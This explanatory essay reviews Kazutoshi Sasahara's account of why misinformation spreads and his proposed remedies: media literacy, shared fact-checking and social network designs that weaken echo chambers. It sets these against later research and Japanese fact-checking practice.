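# Kazutoshi Sasahara's proposals for countering misinformation: literacy, platform design and policy

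## Sasahara's explanation of why false information spreads

Kazutoshi Sasahara is a Japanese computational social scientist who studies human behaviour with large digital records, simulations and online experiments. Sasahara trained in physics and for years published mostly on birdsong, as the list of papers in the Institute of Science Tokyo's *SASAHARA KAZUTOSHI* shows. Sasahara turned to false information during a year at Indiana University that began in April 2016. In an interview, Nagoya University's *No.20 笹原 和俊* (2020), Sasahara recalled watching a divided country elect Donald Trump amid a flood of fake news, and wondering whether technology could slow its spread. Since October 2024 Sasahara has been a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo. Two books present the work to general readers. *Feiku nyūsu o kagaku suru* ("The science of fake news") came out in December 2018, and a revised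 paperback, *フェイクニュースを科学する* (2021), followed that July. *Dīpufeiku no shōgeki* ("The shock of deepfakes"), or *ディープフェイクの衝撃* (2023), came out in March of that year. There seems to be no newer book, since researchmap's *Kazutoshi Sasahara*, an online researcher profile, listed 31 books and other publications in April 2026, as many as the university's list had six months earlier.

On 27 June 2019 Sasahara was one of four guest experts who spoke to a study group on platform services at Japan's communications ministry. The group was working out how Japan should respond to misinformation (false or misleading information, whatever the sharer's intent) and disinformation (false information made or spread to deceive or harm). Sasahara mostly used the looser term "fake news". The fullest short version of Sasahara's argument is in the slides, *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み* ("How fake news spreads") (Sasahara, 2019),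 and the ministry's minutes, *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第10回）* (2019).

Sasahara told the group that fake news is less a problem of content than of a whole "information ecosystem". People are vulnerable to falsehood because of how they think and how they copy one another. Social networks and their algorithms turn this individual weakness into a systemic one. This happens amid information overload and automated fakery, which Sasahara thought were getting worse. The paperback follows the same order, with chapters on people who see only what they want to see, an environment that shows them nothing else, "infinite information, finite cognition" and, finally, prescriptions.

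### Why individuals are vulnerable

A cognitive bias is a systematic mental shortcut that can cause errors of judgement. Wikipedia lists more than 180 of them, and Sasahara's slides group them by the difficulty they help with: too much information, too little meaning, too little time or too little memory. Sasahara regards these shortcuts as a product of evolution. They help people get quickly to whatever concerns them, but they also make false stories easy to believe.

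Sasahara's slides of the same title, *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み*, for a study group at the PHP think tank, single out three biases. Confirmation bias is collecting information that fits one's opinion and ignoring the rest, as when a football fan remembers every refereeing mistake against the home side and none in its favour. The availability heuristic, as Sasahara defines it, makes a claim feel truer each time one encounters it, as when a rumour that a shop is closing becomes more convincing with each neighbour who repeats it. (Psychologists more often call this the illusory truth effect, and use "availability" for judging how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind.) The backfire effect occurs when information that contradicts someone's worldview makes them hold it more firmly, as when a smoker leaves a lecture on lung cancer more convinced that doctors exaggerate.

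Sasahara based his account of the backfire effect on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who had American Twitter users follow political accounts from the other side for a month. Conservatives became more conservative. A single experiment in one country, with a marked effect on one side of politics, is thin support for a general rule. More recent Japanese evidence points to something milder. Researchers at Rissho University found that correct information does little to change the minds of people who believe vaccine conspiracy theories, such as the story that the injections contain microchips, according to Science Portal's *ワクチン陰謀論 信じる人に正しい情報流しても是正効果薄い 立正大* (2026). That is not a backfire, which would require the correct information to strengthen their false beliefs. The believers also strongly distrusted newspapers and television.

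The other individual weakness is social influence. People are influenced by others, above all by those like themselves, and by other people's emotions. A diner picks the restaurant with the longer queue (the bandwagon effect). An employee agrees in a meeting where everyone else has agreed (pressure to conform). New parents make friends with other new parents (homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect).

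Sasahara gives the most evidence for the role of emotion. William Brady and colleagues (2017) counted the words that were moral, emotional or both in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Tweets were more likely to be retweeted with each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hatred", but purely moral words made no difference. In *偽情報の問題の多様な観点* ("Diverse perspectives on the problem of disinformation", 2024), a comment for a law symposium at Keio University, Sasahara added a Chinese study of about 70 million posts by 200,000 users of the social network Weibo. Anger spread further than joy, sadness or disgust, reaching at least the friends of friends of friends. Sasahara concluded that a false post that carries anger or anxiety may spread whether or not anyone believes it.

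### How networks and algorithms amplify the weakness

An echo chamber is a closed group of like-minded, mutually connected users in which the same views keep circulating. An example is a parents' group chat where everyone distrusts a new vaccine because the two parents who disagreed have left. Sasahara told the ministry that people inside such a group come to believe they are the majority and stop accepting other opinions. When a false story reaches the group, nobody doubts it. Sasahara's group had mapped retweets during the 2016 US election and found that liberals retweeted liberals and conservatives retweeted conservatives, with comparatively few retweets between the two. A simulation by Sasahara and colleagues at Indiana suggested that ordinary social influence and unfollowing are enough to produce this split.

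A filter bubble is an information environment narrowed by algorithms that select what they predict a user will like. For example, someone who watches two videos about a miracle diet might be shown little else within days. Each click feeds back into the selection, so each user's bubble reinforces itself. To show how much an algorithm can infer, Sasahara cited work by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who predicted sex, ethnicity and sexual orientation from Facebook "likes" with high accuracy. Sasahara's group tried something similar with tweets, with mixed results. It could tell whether a Twitter user had more than 150 Facebook friends a little over 60% of the time.

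Echo chambers and filter bubbles are easily confused, but the evidence for filter bubbles is weaker. A member of the study group asked about a spare slide showing a 2015 study by Facebook's own researchers. Without filtering, American users on either political side would have had a somewhat over 40% chance of seeing political content from the other side. Their choice of friends cut that figure sharply, and the ranking algorithm then lowered it only slightly. Sasahara concluded that filter bubbles could do harm but did not seem that serious so far. Outsiders could not repeat the analysis because Facebook held the data, and the study left out targeted advertising. Still, the result fits poorly with a diagnosis that lists both echo chambers and filter bubbles as amplifiers. The 2024 comment pairs them again without repeating the reservation about filter bubbles.

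### Overload, automation and the business of attention

Information overload is the simplest part of the environment in which false information spreads. A commuter with two hundred unread items on a phone reads only the headlines and shares one or two without checking them. Bots, which are accounts that post or repost automatically, add to this flow. One might repeat every message with a given hashtag within seconds. Deepfakes add to it too. These are realistic images, sound or video of a person or event synthesised with deep learning, such as a clip of a minister announcing a resignation that never took place.

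By 2024 generative AI had made this part of Sasahara's argument more prominent. He warned that in the extreme case, where nobody can tell a fake from a genuine record, the words "true" and "false" both lose their meaning. Liars then benefit, which commentators call the liar's dividend. For example, a politician who really was filmed taking a bribe can dismiss the video as synthetic.

The Keio comment also gave an economic account, which the 2019 talk had lacked. Sasahara wrote that disinformation is both a social phenomenon and an economic one that arises from the platforms' business. In the attention economy, people's attention is scarce and companies turn it into money. A free video app, for example, earns more if its users stay ten minutes longer, whatever they watch. Network effects, in which each new user makes a platform more worth joining, multiply users and posts, and the attention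 economy turns that growth into revenue. Sasahara added that platforms build in designs and algorithms that foster dependence, often called "dark patterns". An endless feed is a familiar example.

Though only a few paragraphs long, this addition changes Sasahara's explanation. In the 2019 version, platforms mostly bring human weaknesses together and amplify them. In the 2024 version, platform operators also have a reason to leave things as they are. Sasahara concluded that anyone writing legal rules against disinformation has to consider social and economic constraints together, which is part of why such rules are hard to write.

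### The early findings and what came after them

In 2019 Sasahara's explanation relied heavily on two American studies. Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, in *Science* in 2018, tracked how stories that fact-checking organisations had rated true or false spread through English-language tweets from Twitter's founding year to 2017. False stories travelled further down the chain of retweets than true ones, reached many more people, and reached a depth of ten retweets far sooner. Political stories were the largest group. Nir Grinberg and colleagues, in the same journal a year later, found that 0.1% of users accounted for 80% of fake-news shares. Older users and users on the far right were more likely to share fake news.

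The studies measured different things. The PHP slides define fake news either by content (fact-checkers have judged the item false) or by source (the item links to a fake site). Vosoughi and colleagues mainly used the content definition, while Grinberg and colleagues counted material from dubious sources.

Grinberg's result is also in tension with the rest of Sasahara's account, because biases and social influence affect everyone, yet one user in a thousand does most of the sharing. Perhaps these general weaknesses explain why people believe the false information that reaches them, and something else explains why a small group shares so much of it. Sasahara did not raise this with the ministry, except to suggest that literacy teaching should reach older people in particular.

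Later work has shifted attention from false posts to misleading ones. Sasahara's 2024 comment cites Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who estimated that year how much Facebook posts could discourage vaccination. They found that posts such as "healthy doctor dies two weeks after vaccination" had more potential influence than outright falsehoods. Such a headline may be accurate, but it misleads by suggesting that the vaccine killed the doctor. Sasahara guessed that anxious users keep coming back to this material. If Allen and colleagues are right, the studies of 2018 and 2019 covered the less damaging part of the problem.

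At the same ministry meeting, Narihara, a legal scholar from Kyushu University, reported American research that posed a more basic challenge to Sasahara's explanation. Economists at New York University and Stanford had estimated that the average adult saw one or a few fake stories during the 2016 campaign, probably too few to decide the result. A Harvard group argued that algorithms, targeted advertising and Russian falsehoods were secondary causes, and that the root cause was about thirty years of growing partisan division in American politics and media. Sasahara did not contest the point about the election, and answered only that fake news had certainly thrown society and politics into confusion. That reply is fair but limited. If the Harvard group is right, an account of the ecosystem limited to social networks is too narrow, and remedies for the networks will not address the larger cause.

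### Two lists of remedies

Sasahara's 2019 slides end with four remedies, and the 2024 comment ends with four more. Neither text matches each remedy to a cause, but most of the remedies fit one part of the explanation fairly well.

| Part of the diagnosis | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias and social influence | Shared respect for facts; media literacy | Stronger media literacy education |
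| Echo chambers and filter bubbles | None | None |
| Information overload | Fact-checking as social infrastructure | None |
| Automated and synthetic fakery | Suppression of automated malice by platforms | Content authenticity technology; detection of AI-generated content |
| Attention economy and designs that trap users | None | Updated law |

Literacy works on individuals, because people who know about confirmation bias may notice it in themselves. Respect for facts, which Sasahara describes as the premise that "facts are important", is meant to hold for a whole society, and it is the vaguest item on either list. Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing the verdict. It helps with overload because one person's checking can spare thousands of others the same work. Platforms aim their suppression at bots and at falsehoods that follow a known pattern.

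Respect for facts appears only on the slide. The slide is also the only place where Sasahara lists suppression by platforms as a remedy, but according to the minutes, Sasahara gave part of the argument for it aloud, citing research that found freezing bots effective in reducing false news. Sasahara added that nobody needs to chase every fake story, because new ones mostly imitate old ones and AI can deal with the typical patterns.

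The 2024 list includes detection, which tries to recognise synthetic material after it has appeared, and content authenticity technology, which shows where a digital file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Authenticity technology is the better answer to the liar's dividend because it gives people a way to show that an honest recording is genuine. Updated law is the only item on the list that could affect the business of attention, which users cannot change however skilled they are, though Sasahara's one sentence on it mentions only regulation suited to the present day.

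Surprisingly, the table's row for echo chambers is empty. Neither list has a remedy for them, although they are the part of the problem that Sasahara has modelled personally. In the 2019 talk, however, Sasahara suggested mixing some dissimilar accounts into the ones a user follows. The PHP slides go further and propose a network that nudges people towards unexpected connections. A nudge is a design that steers people towards a choice while leaving them free to choose otherwise, such as a canteen putting fruit at eye level and cake behind it.

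Fact-checking is on Sasahara's 2019 list of remedies but not his 2024 list, and media literacy is the only remedy on both. The omission may mean little, because he wrote the later list as a response to generative AI in particular. But the same 2024 comment also gives a reason to expect less from fact-checking. Sasahara and Wentao Xu had followed the QAnon conspiracy theory on Twitter for about two years of the pandemic and saw it absorb American politics, human rights, religion and the virus into one open-ended story. Sasahara wrote that it is hard to counter such a story with a single fact.

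## Media literacy and fact-checking

Media literacy is the only remedy on both lists. One of Sasahara's 2019 slides outlines a media literacy course, labelled "one proposal". Students would learn what kinds of false news exist, how cognitive biases, social influence and the spread of emotion shape people's responses to it, and how echo chambers and filter bubbles affect what reaches them. An e-learning platform would offer the course to everyone from primary school children to the elderly. The content is closer to a science course than to a list of warning signs, and students should come away able to explain why a rumour appeared on their phone and why they wanted to believe it.

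A spare slide lists seven kinds of false news, taken from First Draft, a nonprofit that trained journalists to verify online material. The table gives an example of each kind, and four of the examples are real cases from a Japan Fact-check Center newsletter, *衆院選党首討論での訂正、報告書と再発防止計画を公開* (2026).

| Type | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | Some readers take a joke seriously | A comedy site reports that the government has banned Mondays |
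| False connection | The headline or picture does not match the story | "Star arrested" above an article about a film role |
| Misleading content | The framing of true material gives a wrong impression | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's words that something does "not guarantee peace from tomorrow", without the start of the sentence, "the peace we had until yesterday" |
| False context | Genuine material appears with the wrong time or place | A photograph of an old flood, posted as today's |
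| Imposter content | Someone poses as a genuine source | An email in the name of the insurer Dai-ichi Life that leads to a fake site |
| Manipulated content | Someone has altered genuine material | A poster of Saitama's governor with "for foreigners" added to a slogan about the best place in Japan to live |
| Fabricated content | Someone has made the whole thing up | A claim that Takaichi had announced the end of public pensions |

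Different types of misinformation need different defences. Checking the sender's address may expose the fake email, but readers can only see the problem with the clipped quotation by checking it against the full speech, because Takaichi did say those words.

Japan's communications ministry already offers something similar, a lecture of about 50 minutes for all ages, which it adapted from an EU programme, according to its lecturer's guide, *インターネットとの向き合い方*. The second edition of the slides (2025) covers the kinds of false information, why people fall for it, what happens when they do and how to avoid it. A lecture this short leaves little time for the networks and algorithms that Sasahara wanted to include.

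The Japan Fact-check Center's free online course is closer to Sasahara's idea. It has ten lessons on theory, including biases and algorithms, and ten on practical skills such as verifying images. People who pass an exam can take a 90-minute class for instructors, which the Center was still holding monthly in November 2026, according to another newsletter, *政府広報に陰謀論系YouTuberを起用* (2026). By late 2024, 93.1% of viewers had said the course taught them something about false information. This figure measures satisfaction, and the viewers may be no better at spotting fakes. Sasahara also takes the subject to general audiences, and the researchmap profile lists a BIGLOBE web feature on fake news in December 2025 and a Nippon TV special on not being fooled in January 2026.

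### The rewriting experiment

Sasahara's group has looked for features of language that might help identify fake news. *エコーチェンバーを緩和するソーシャル・ネットワーキング原理の創出と実証* (2023), Sasahara's final report on a research grant, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 2,480 people online and wrote accurate news stories on four topics: politics and the economy, science, gossip, and COVID-19. They showed participants these stories at random and asked them to turn each one into fake news that many people would share, with as few changes as possible. They then compared the originals with the rewritten versions, using several dictionaries that sort words by type.

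The fakes contained more angry words, more negative words and more exaggeration. A story about a city raising bus fares by ten yen might become one about a city "robbing" its passengers with an "outrageous" increase. This fits William Brady's finding about moral and emotional words in tweets, and it suggests that readers could make a habit of checking posts that anger them or sound exaggerated before sharing them.

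The experiment recorded what people think makes a fake story shareable. Nobody shared the stories, so it cannot show whether the angrier versions would have spread further. Participants may have copied their idea of what fake news sounds like. They also had to make the story both false and popular, and they might have added just as much anger to a true story if the researchers had asked only for popularity. In that case, anger would be a sign that the writer wants attention, as honest campaigners and newspapers also do. Sasahara suggested that these may be common features of fake stories that spread in echo chambers, but the participants were not in one. In 2023 the group still listed the full paper as in preparation.

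### Whether reflection protects people

A course on biases assumes that people who understand their own thinking will judge better. There is some reason to hope so. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) found that people who do well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, are also better at recognising false news. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 11,000 yen together, and the bat costs 10,000 yen more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 1,000 yen, but the correct answer is 500 yen.

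In a 2026 study for the communications ministry, *偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響*, Professor Yasuno's team at Chuo University tested whether working through such puzzles makes people more careful. The team split 600 people into three groups by the last digit of their birthdays. One group did three puzzles and saw the answers, one did the puzzles without seeing the answers, and one did no puzzles. Everyone then marked the headlines they thought might be true in a mixture of true and false ones. The puzzles made no difference to how many false headlines people believed.

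In a second experiment, with 810 people, puzzles with answers helped only those who knew more about politics, and only when the list of headlines was long. Only 17 of the people who did these puzzles got full marks for political knowledge, so this result may well be due to chance. People who solved more puzzles doubted more of the false headlines, but those who solved all three also doubted more of the true ones. People who knew more about politics likewise doubted more headlines of both kinds.

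None of the participants took a course on biases, so the experiments do not refute Sasahara's plan, but they suggest that a few minutes of careful thinking is not enough. They also show that a trial of any literacy course should include true stories, because a student who distrusts everything would get full marks on a test made up only of fakes.

Yasuno's team also surveyed 2,500 people aged 20 to 69 in December 2025. People who said they listened to opponents, tried to be objective and considered many points of view had seen more of the survey's seven false stories and believed slightly more of them. The researchers had expected such critical thinkers to have seen fewer. The link with belief was weak (about 3% more stories for each point on a scale from 3 to 15) and only just statistically significant. Careful readers may remember more of what they see, or looking for other opinions and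 supporting evidence may lead people to more falsehoods. The team cited Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. It recommended that teachers not only tell people to seek out evidence but also warn them that it is sometimes hard to judge the truth on their own.

The Chuo survey also offers some evidence on whom to teach first, though Sasahara's course is for all ages. Younger people in the survey had seen more of the false stories, believed more of them and discussed more of them online. By the team's estimates, a 25-year-old believed roughly twice as many as an otherwise similar 65-year-old. The American finding that older users share more fake news would instead suggest starting with older people. The survey used an online panel and left out people over 69, so it may have missed the older people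 most at risk. Still, its results are a reason not to give schools lower priority than older people in Japan.

### Corrections and advance warnings

If the backfire effect were common, fact-checking would do more harm than good. In 2019 Sasahara presented the effect as established, but Christopher Bail's experiment did not test what happens when someone corrects a false belief. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested this with more than 10,000 Americans and 52 issues in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and none of their corrections backfired.

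The idea of backfire has lasted longer in government. *具体的な方策（普及啓発・リテラシー向上・人材育成等）に関する論点（案）* (2024), a May 2024 paper by the secretariat of a communications ministry panel, still gave it as one reason for "prebunking", or warning people before they meet a falsehood. The paper's other reasons are better. A false claim can go on influencing people after they accept the correction, and a fact-check can introduce a rumour to people who had never heard it.

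Prebunking works somewhat like a vaccine. People see an example of a trick and learn how it works, so that they recognise it when someone tries it on them. In November 2026, for example, the Japan Fact-check Center described four patterns in false posts about immigrants, and used the altered Saitama poster as an example of attributing invented words to a politician. Prebunking is on neither of Sasahara's lists, but it fits Sasahara's observation that new fakes mostly imitate old ones.

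The ministry's secretariat wrote that prebunking had made people more resistant to false information in trials, but that most of these trials were European or American and Japan lacked research on how well it works in the country. Ushiwaka, a researcher at Japan's defence research institute, wrote in *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性* (2026) that Japan still seemed to concentrate on checking claims after they had spread.

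### A shared store of verdicts

Sasahara's plan for fact-checking also comes from a single 2019 slide. Someone asks for a claim to be checked, say that a town's tap water contains a banned chemical. A platform matches the request with a person who offers to check it, perhaps a chemist. The platform stores the verdict so that others can publicise it, teach media literacy with it or use it to train AI. Donations and crowdfunding pay for all this. Sasahara's example was Metafact, a website where researchers answer questions from the public.

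FactCheck Initiative Japan, a small nonprofit, does something like the matching. During the upper house election of July 2025, it passed doubtful claims to television stations, newspapers and other media that were running fact-checks, according to its annual report for fiscal 2025 (*2025年度 事業報告書*). It also keeps a database of fact-checks, but it has struggled to add entries regularly since moderators and office staff left. Under the proposal on Sasahara's slide, donations would have to pay the people who maintain a shared database.

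The Japan Fact-check Center is a larger operation. In February 2020, the study group that had heard from Sasahara published a report encouraging private initiatives. The Safer Internet Association, whose members are mainly Japanese internet companies, then gathered experts to discuss the matter and set up the Center in October 2022. The Center's activity report recounts this history without mentioning Sasahara.

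The public can send claims to the Center through the messaging app LINE, but its editors decide what to check based on how many people a claim affects, how severely, and how close it is to their lives. Journalists and paid student interns, rather than an open marketplace of volunteers, then do the checking with help from the association's researchers. The Center reuses its verdicts much as Sasahara proposed. An AI chatbot on LINE answers questions using a store of more than 500 articles, the Center's lessons draw on its past checks, and it advises Japanese companies developing tools against disinformation.

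The Center's stored fact-checks seem to be most useful in web searches. The Center admits that most of its articles spread less widely on X than the claims they correct. But someone who sees a post about "chemtrails", the supposed poison in aircraft trails, may well search for the word. Before the Center checked the claim in October 2022, searches mostly returned personal blogs and other unreliable sites warning about chemtrails. The Center's article now ranks high and draws thousands of readers a month. This is good evidence that people find the article, but not that it changes their minds.

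Speed and volume are harder for fact-checkers to manage. Daisuke Furuta, the Center's editor-in-chief, reported in early 2026 that its monthly output had risen from 10 items to more than 40, including videos. For the general election that February, the Center published 25 fact-checks and six explainers. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University surveyed 1,793 voters just after the polls closed, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). About half had seen at least one of five confirmed falsehoods, and about 80% of those voters believed what they saw. Ogasawara thought the news media had failed to keep up with the volume of falsehoods. Even in a quieter month, one post drew 573,000 views between 11 November 2026, when it appeared, and 24 November, when the Center was checking it. The post claimed that Japan's media had ignored a mocking climate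 "award" to the country.

The Center's money also comes from a narrower range of sources than Sasahara had in mind. In fiscal 2024 it took in about 50 million yen, 90% of it from Google.org, Meta and LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan. It spent 62 million yen and covered the difference from savings. The Center warns that losing one large donor could halt its work within months, as happened to a fact-checking centre at Seoul National University. Sasahara's 2024 argument makes this arrangement awkward, because companies that profit from attention are paying to counter misinformation, one of the effects of that business. The Center keeps a separate budget and gives its editors the final say over what to check, and a committee of experts reviews their work.

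That committee had a serious case to deal with in 2026. On 5 February, three days before the election, the Center published a check of what party leaders had said in a debate. Staff had used AI to pick out the points to check but had not compared its output with the video, and the article included a remark that nobody had made. 日本時事新聞's *日本ファクトチェックセンター、衆院選の党首討論記事で実在しない発言を掲載* (2026) identified the supposed speaker as Akiko Oishi of the party Reiwa Shinsengumi. An outsider complained in June, and the Center removed the remark and apologised about five months after publication.

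The committee then asked for a wider investigation. In November the Center published its findings in *2026年衆院選 党首討論記事の訂正に関する報告書と再発防止計画の公表について* (2026). They included faults in how staff had assessed primary sources, worded verdicts, kept records, and edited and published the article. The Center deserves credit for publishing these findings, but the case shows a risk in Sasahara's plan. A newspaper can correct a mistake in one article, but a mistake in a shared store can also end up in lessons, chatbot answers and AI training data, and someone has to find every copy. Sasahara's slide has no step for correcting a verdict.

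### Stories and headlines that facts do not settle

In the 2024 Keio comment, Sasahara gave reasons why even a prompt and accurate fact-check may not be enough. One is that a conspiracy theory can keep growing. Sasahara and Wentao Xu tracked QAnon by looking at which hashtags people used together. For instance, if tweets with a QAnon tag increasingly carried a vaccine tag too, the theory was probably expanding to include vaccines. The group of users who mentioned QAnon kept growing during the pandemic, and the theory spread to France, Spain, Italy and Japan.

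Sasahara doubts that single facts can counter a conspiracy theory like QAnon. This is sensible, because if a fact-checker establishes that a politician was not at a certain house on a certain night, believers can claim it was another house or decide that the fact-checker is part of the plot. The Rissho University research on vaccine conspiracy theories also supports his doubts, but the QAnon study tracked how the theory grew and did not test any corrections.

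Misleading content that is not plainly false is a bigger problem for fact-checkers. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments on how vaccine stories affected people's willingness to get vaccinated with data on how many Facebook users saw each story. They estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines reduced this willingness 46 times as much in total as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. Flagged falsehoods did more harm per view, but relatively few people saw them, while stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the site. Sasahara's summary that misleading posts have more potential influence than outright falsehoods is therefore true of their total effect, but not of their effect per view.

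The Center checks only statements of fact, and rates them as accurate, almost accurate, baseless, inaccurate or false. With Takaichi's clipped quotation, it could point to the missing half of the sentence. A headline reporting that a healthy doctor died two weeks after a vaccination is accurate if the death happened, but it omits how many healthy doctors die in any two weeks, vaccinated or not. A literacy course could teach people to ask for that number, and this may be the strongest argument for Sasahara's inclusion of misleading content among the types to teach. The rewriting experiment would not help here, because the headline contains neither anger nor exaggeration.

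## Redesigning social networks to weaken echo chambers

Sasahara's proposals for social networks come from a computer model built with colleagues at Indiana University. In an early version from 2017, Sasahara, Ciampaglia and colleagues named unfollowing as a major driver of polarisation. The full version was Sasahara, Chen and colleagues' *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers* (2019). It appeared in a journal in 2021 as *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, a more cautious title that describes the findings better.

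### How the model works

The model is a small artificial social network whose users each hold an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single question. If the question is whether to restart a nuclear plant, −1 might mean complete opposition and 1 complete support. At each step, the program picks one user and shows them the latest messages from the accounts they follow. Each message is also a number, the opinion of the user who first wrote it.

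Users have a tolerance, ε (epsilon). A message is acceptable if it differs from the user's own opinion by less than ε, and only acceptable messages change the user's mind:

new opinion = old opinion + μ × the average gap between the acceptable messages and the old opinion

μ (mu) is the strength of social influence. At 0 the user ignores everyone, and at 1 the user's opinion moves all the way to the average of the acceptable messages.

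Suppose a user's opinion is 0.2, ε is 0.4 and μ is 0.5, and the user sees four messages: 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.6. The first three are within 0.4 of the user's opinion, with gaps of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.1. Multiplying that by μ gives 0.05, so the new opinion is 0.25. The fourth message is 0.8 away and has no effect.

The user then reposts an acceptable message with probability p, and otherwise posts a new message with their own opinion, now 0.25. Finally, with probability q, the user unfollows someone who sent an unacceptable message, here the sender of −0.6, and follows someone else. The new account can be anyone, someone whose message has appeared in the feed, or someone the platform recommends.

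These steps, repeated many times, split the network into like-minded groups with few links between them. This happens quickly even when influence and unfollowing are both weak, and sooner when influence is stronger and unfollowing more frequent. Sasahara explained the results to the communications ministry's study group in May 2023, according to the minutes, *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第44回）* (2023). In the model, divisions appear with or without social networks, but social networks speed them up.

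Users form more closed triangles when they choose new accounts to follow from their feed or from recommendations than when they choose at random. If Aoi follows Ken and Mei, and Ken also follows Mei, then Mei's opinion can reach Aoi twice, once directly and once through Ken. Aoi may mistake this for two people agreeing. Choosing from the feed or from recommendations also produces a few users with very many followers, even though nobody in the model starts out more persuasive than anyone else.

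These results suggest that platforms could recommend fewer friends of friends, give users less reason to copy their peers, or prompt them to reconsider before unfollowing someone they disagree with. But if even weak influence and rare unfollowing lead to echo chambers, reducing both would mostly delay them. Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2022), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, note that the model can instead settle into a single group once tolerance (ε) reaches about 0.6, though they doubt that anyone can easily raise people's tolerance on a site like Twitter.

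The paper reports that its predictions fit Twitter data. This shows that the mechanism could produce the pattern, but other mechanisms could too. Currin and colleagues also used a model in which users interact more with people who think like them but never follow or unfollow anyone, and other researchers have matched that model to Twitter too. In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system* (2024), simulated people polarised through confirmation bias alone, and one-sided exposure only made the split faster and deeper. If that is closer to the truth, a perfectly mixed network would still polarise. The model also covers only one topic, although Nagura and Akiyama (2023), in *SNSにおけるトピックス数の増加が意見の分極化とエコーチェンバーに与える影響*, found that opinions still polarise when simulated users discuss several.

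### Unexpected connections

In *Polyphony*, Sasahara, Sugano and colleagues (2020) propose a two-part remedy, a "social networking principle". A network should limit the influence of peers and nudge users towards unexpected connections based on a variety of personal attributes. For example, a supporter of nuclear power might meet an opponent because both keep bees. The researchers hope that such weak ties will keep forming and keep information varied across the whole network.

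A demonstration with the newspaper Nikkei in June 2019 illustrated the second part. According to Sasahara's slides for the ministry, adding connections to dissimilar accounts made the information in a timeline more diverse. That result is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show whether people would read the new posts, believe them or keep following the accounts.

Polyphony was a working social network in which users could hear one another's posts as voice recordings. It hid the number of likes so that nobody could tell which posts were popular. When it introduced two users, it used sound to indicate how compatible they were, a feature for which Sasahara's team applied for a patent. The introductions served as a nudge that users could ignore.

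Sasahara's slides for the PHP think tank list memorable events on Polyphony. Users developed their own emoji culture, graduate students encouraged one another late at night, and a teacher kept sending the students likes. Arguments rarely escalated, which Sasahara attributed to the sound of the human voice and a rule allowing only one reply. But there was no comparison group, and a network where students chat with their teacher would probably be polite even without voices. None of the listed events concerns misinformation or users' opinions.

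A grant of 12.3 million yen funded this line of research from 2019 to 2022. The plan was to propose a networking principle and verify it in an online behavioural experiment. The final report describes studies of real echo chambers and the experiment in which people rewrote true stories as fake ones, but no test of the principle. It presents the findings as a foundation for new principles, a more modest result than the one planned. Sasahara told the ministry in May 2023 that the Polyphony experiment had ended, and the Institute of Science Tokyo's list of his papers included no evaluation of it as of October 2025.

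At the 2023 meeting, Sasahara said that researchers define and measure echo chambers differently, that the effects may be small, and that warnings about them may be exaggerated. Sasahara wanted basic research to establish that an intervention works before platforms gradually introduce it, a standard Polyphony does not yet meet.

### Exposure without persuasion

The model gives a reason to doubt the remedy. Suppose a platform persuades the user whose opinion is 0.2 to keep following the sender of the −0.6 message. The feed is now more diverse, but the user's opinion still moves to 0.25, as it would have without that message, because in the model messages too far from a user's opinion have no effect on it.

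Sasahara's later version of the proposal partly avoids this problem. The slides for the 2023 meeting, *エコーチェンバーとフィルターバブル*, suggest that an algorithm should look for people who are "similar but slightly different". If the user at 0.2 meets someone at −0.1, the gap is −0.3, which is within the tolerance. The four acceptable gaps now average zero, and the user stays at 0.2 instead of drifting to 0.25. In the model, then, a mild disagreement can prevent drift that a strong one cannot. An experiment with Polyphony could have tested whether real people respond this way.

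Currin and colleagues tried a different change to Sasahara's model, showing each user the opinion of another user chosen at random. With a moderately strong nudge from that opinion, the usual two or three camps did not form. Breaking up existing camps took much longer and did not always work. But the result assumes that the random opinion influences users however far it is from their own, which the tolerance limit in Sasahara's model rules out. From their other model, the researchers concluded that random connections alone might not be enough, and that showing people how their opinion compares with the middle ground looked more promising.

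Real users may also move away from opinions they dislike, which the model does not allow. In Christopher Bail's 2018 experiment, conservatives became more conservative after a month of seeing opposing messages. Liberals became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The messages came from politicians and other prominent voices, whereas Polyphony was meant to introduce ordinary people who have something in common, so the experiment did not test Polyphony directly.

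Sasahara's own group has found that contact between camps can be hostile. In a study of English and Japanese tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, opponents of vaccination could see other views and often replied to people outside their group, but they used much more toxic language than other users. They were particularly abusive towards news accounts with many followers.

Ro'ee Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. Levy invited American Facebook users to subscribe to either liberal or conservative news outlets. People who received news from the other side became somewhat less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions did not change. This fits the model's prediction that people can be exposed to opposing views without being persuaded, and suggests that Sasahara's remedy might reduce hostility even if it doesn't change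 beliefs.

### Experiments on whole feeds

Researchers working with Meta ran much larger experiments during the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by around a third for three months. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their political attitudes and belief in false claims did not measurably change. Of all the experiments, this one bears most directly on Sasahara's larger argument that echo chambers amplify misinformation, because it tested whether people in a weaker echo chamber believe fewer falsehoods.

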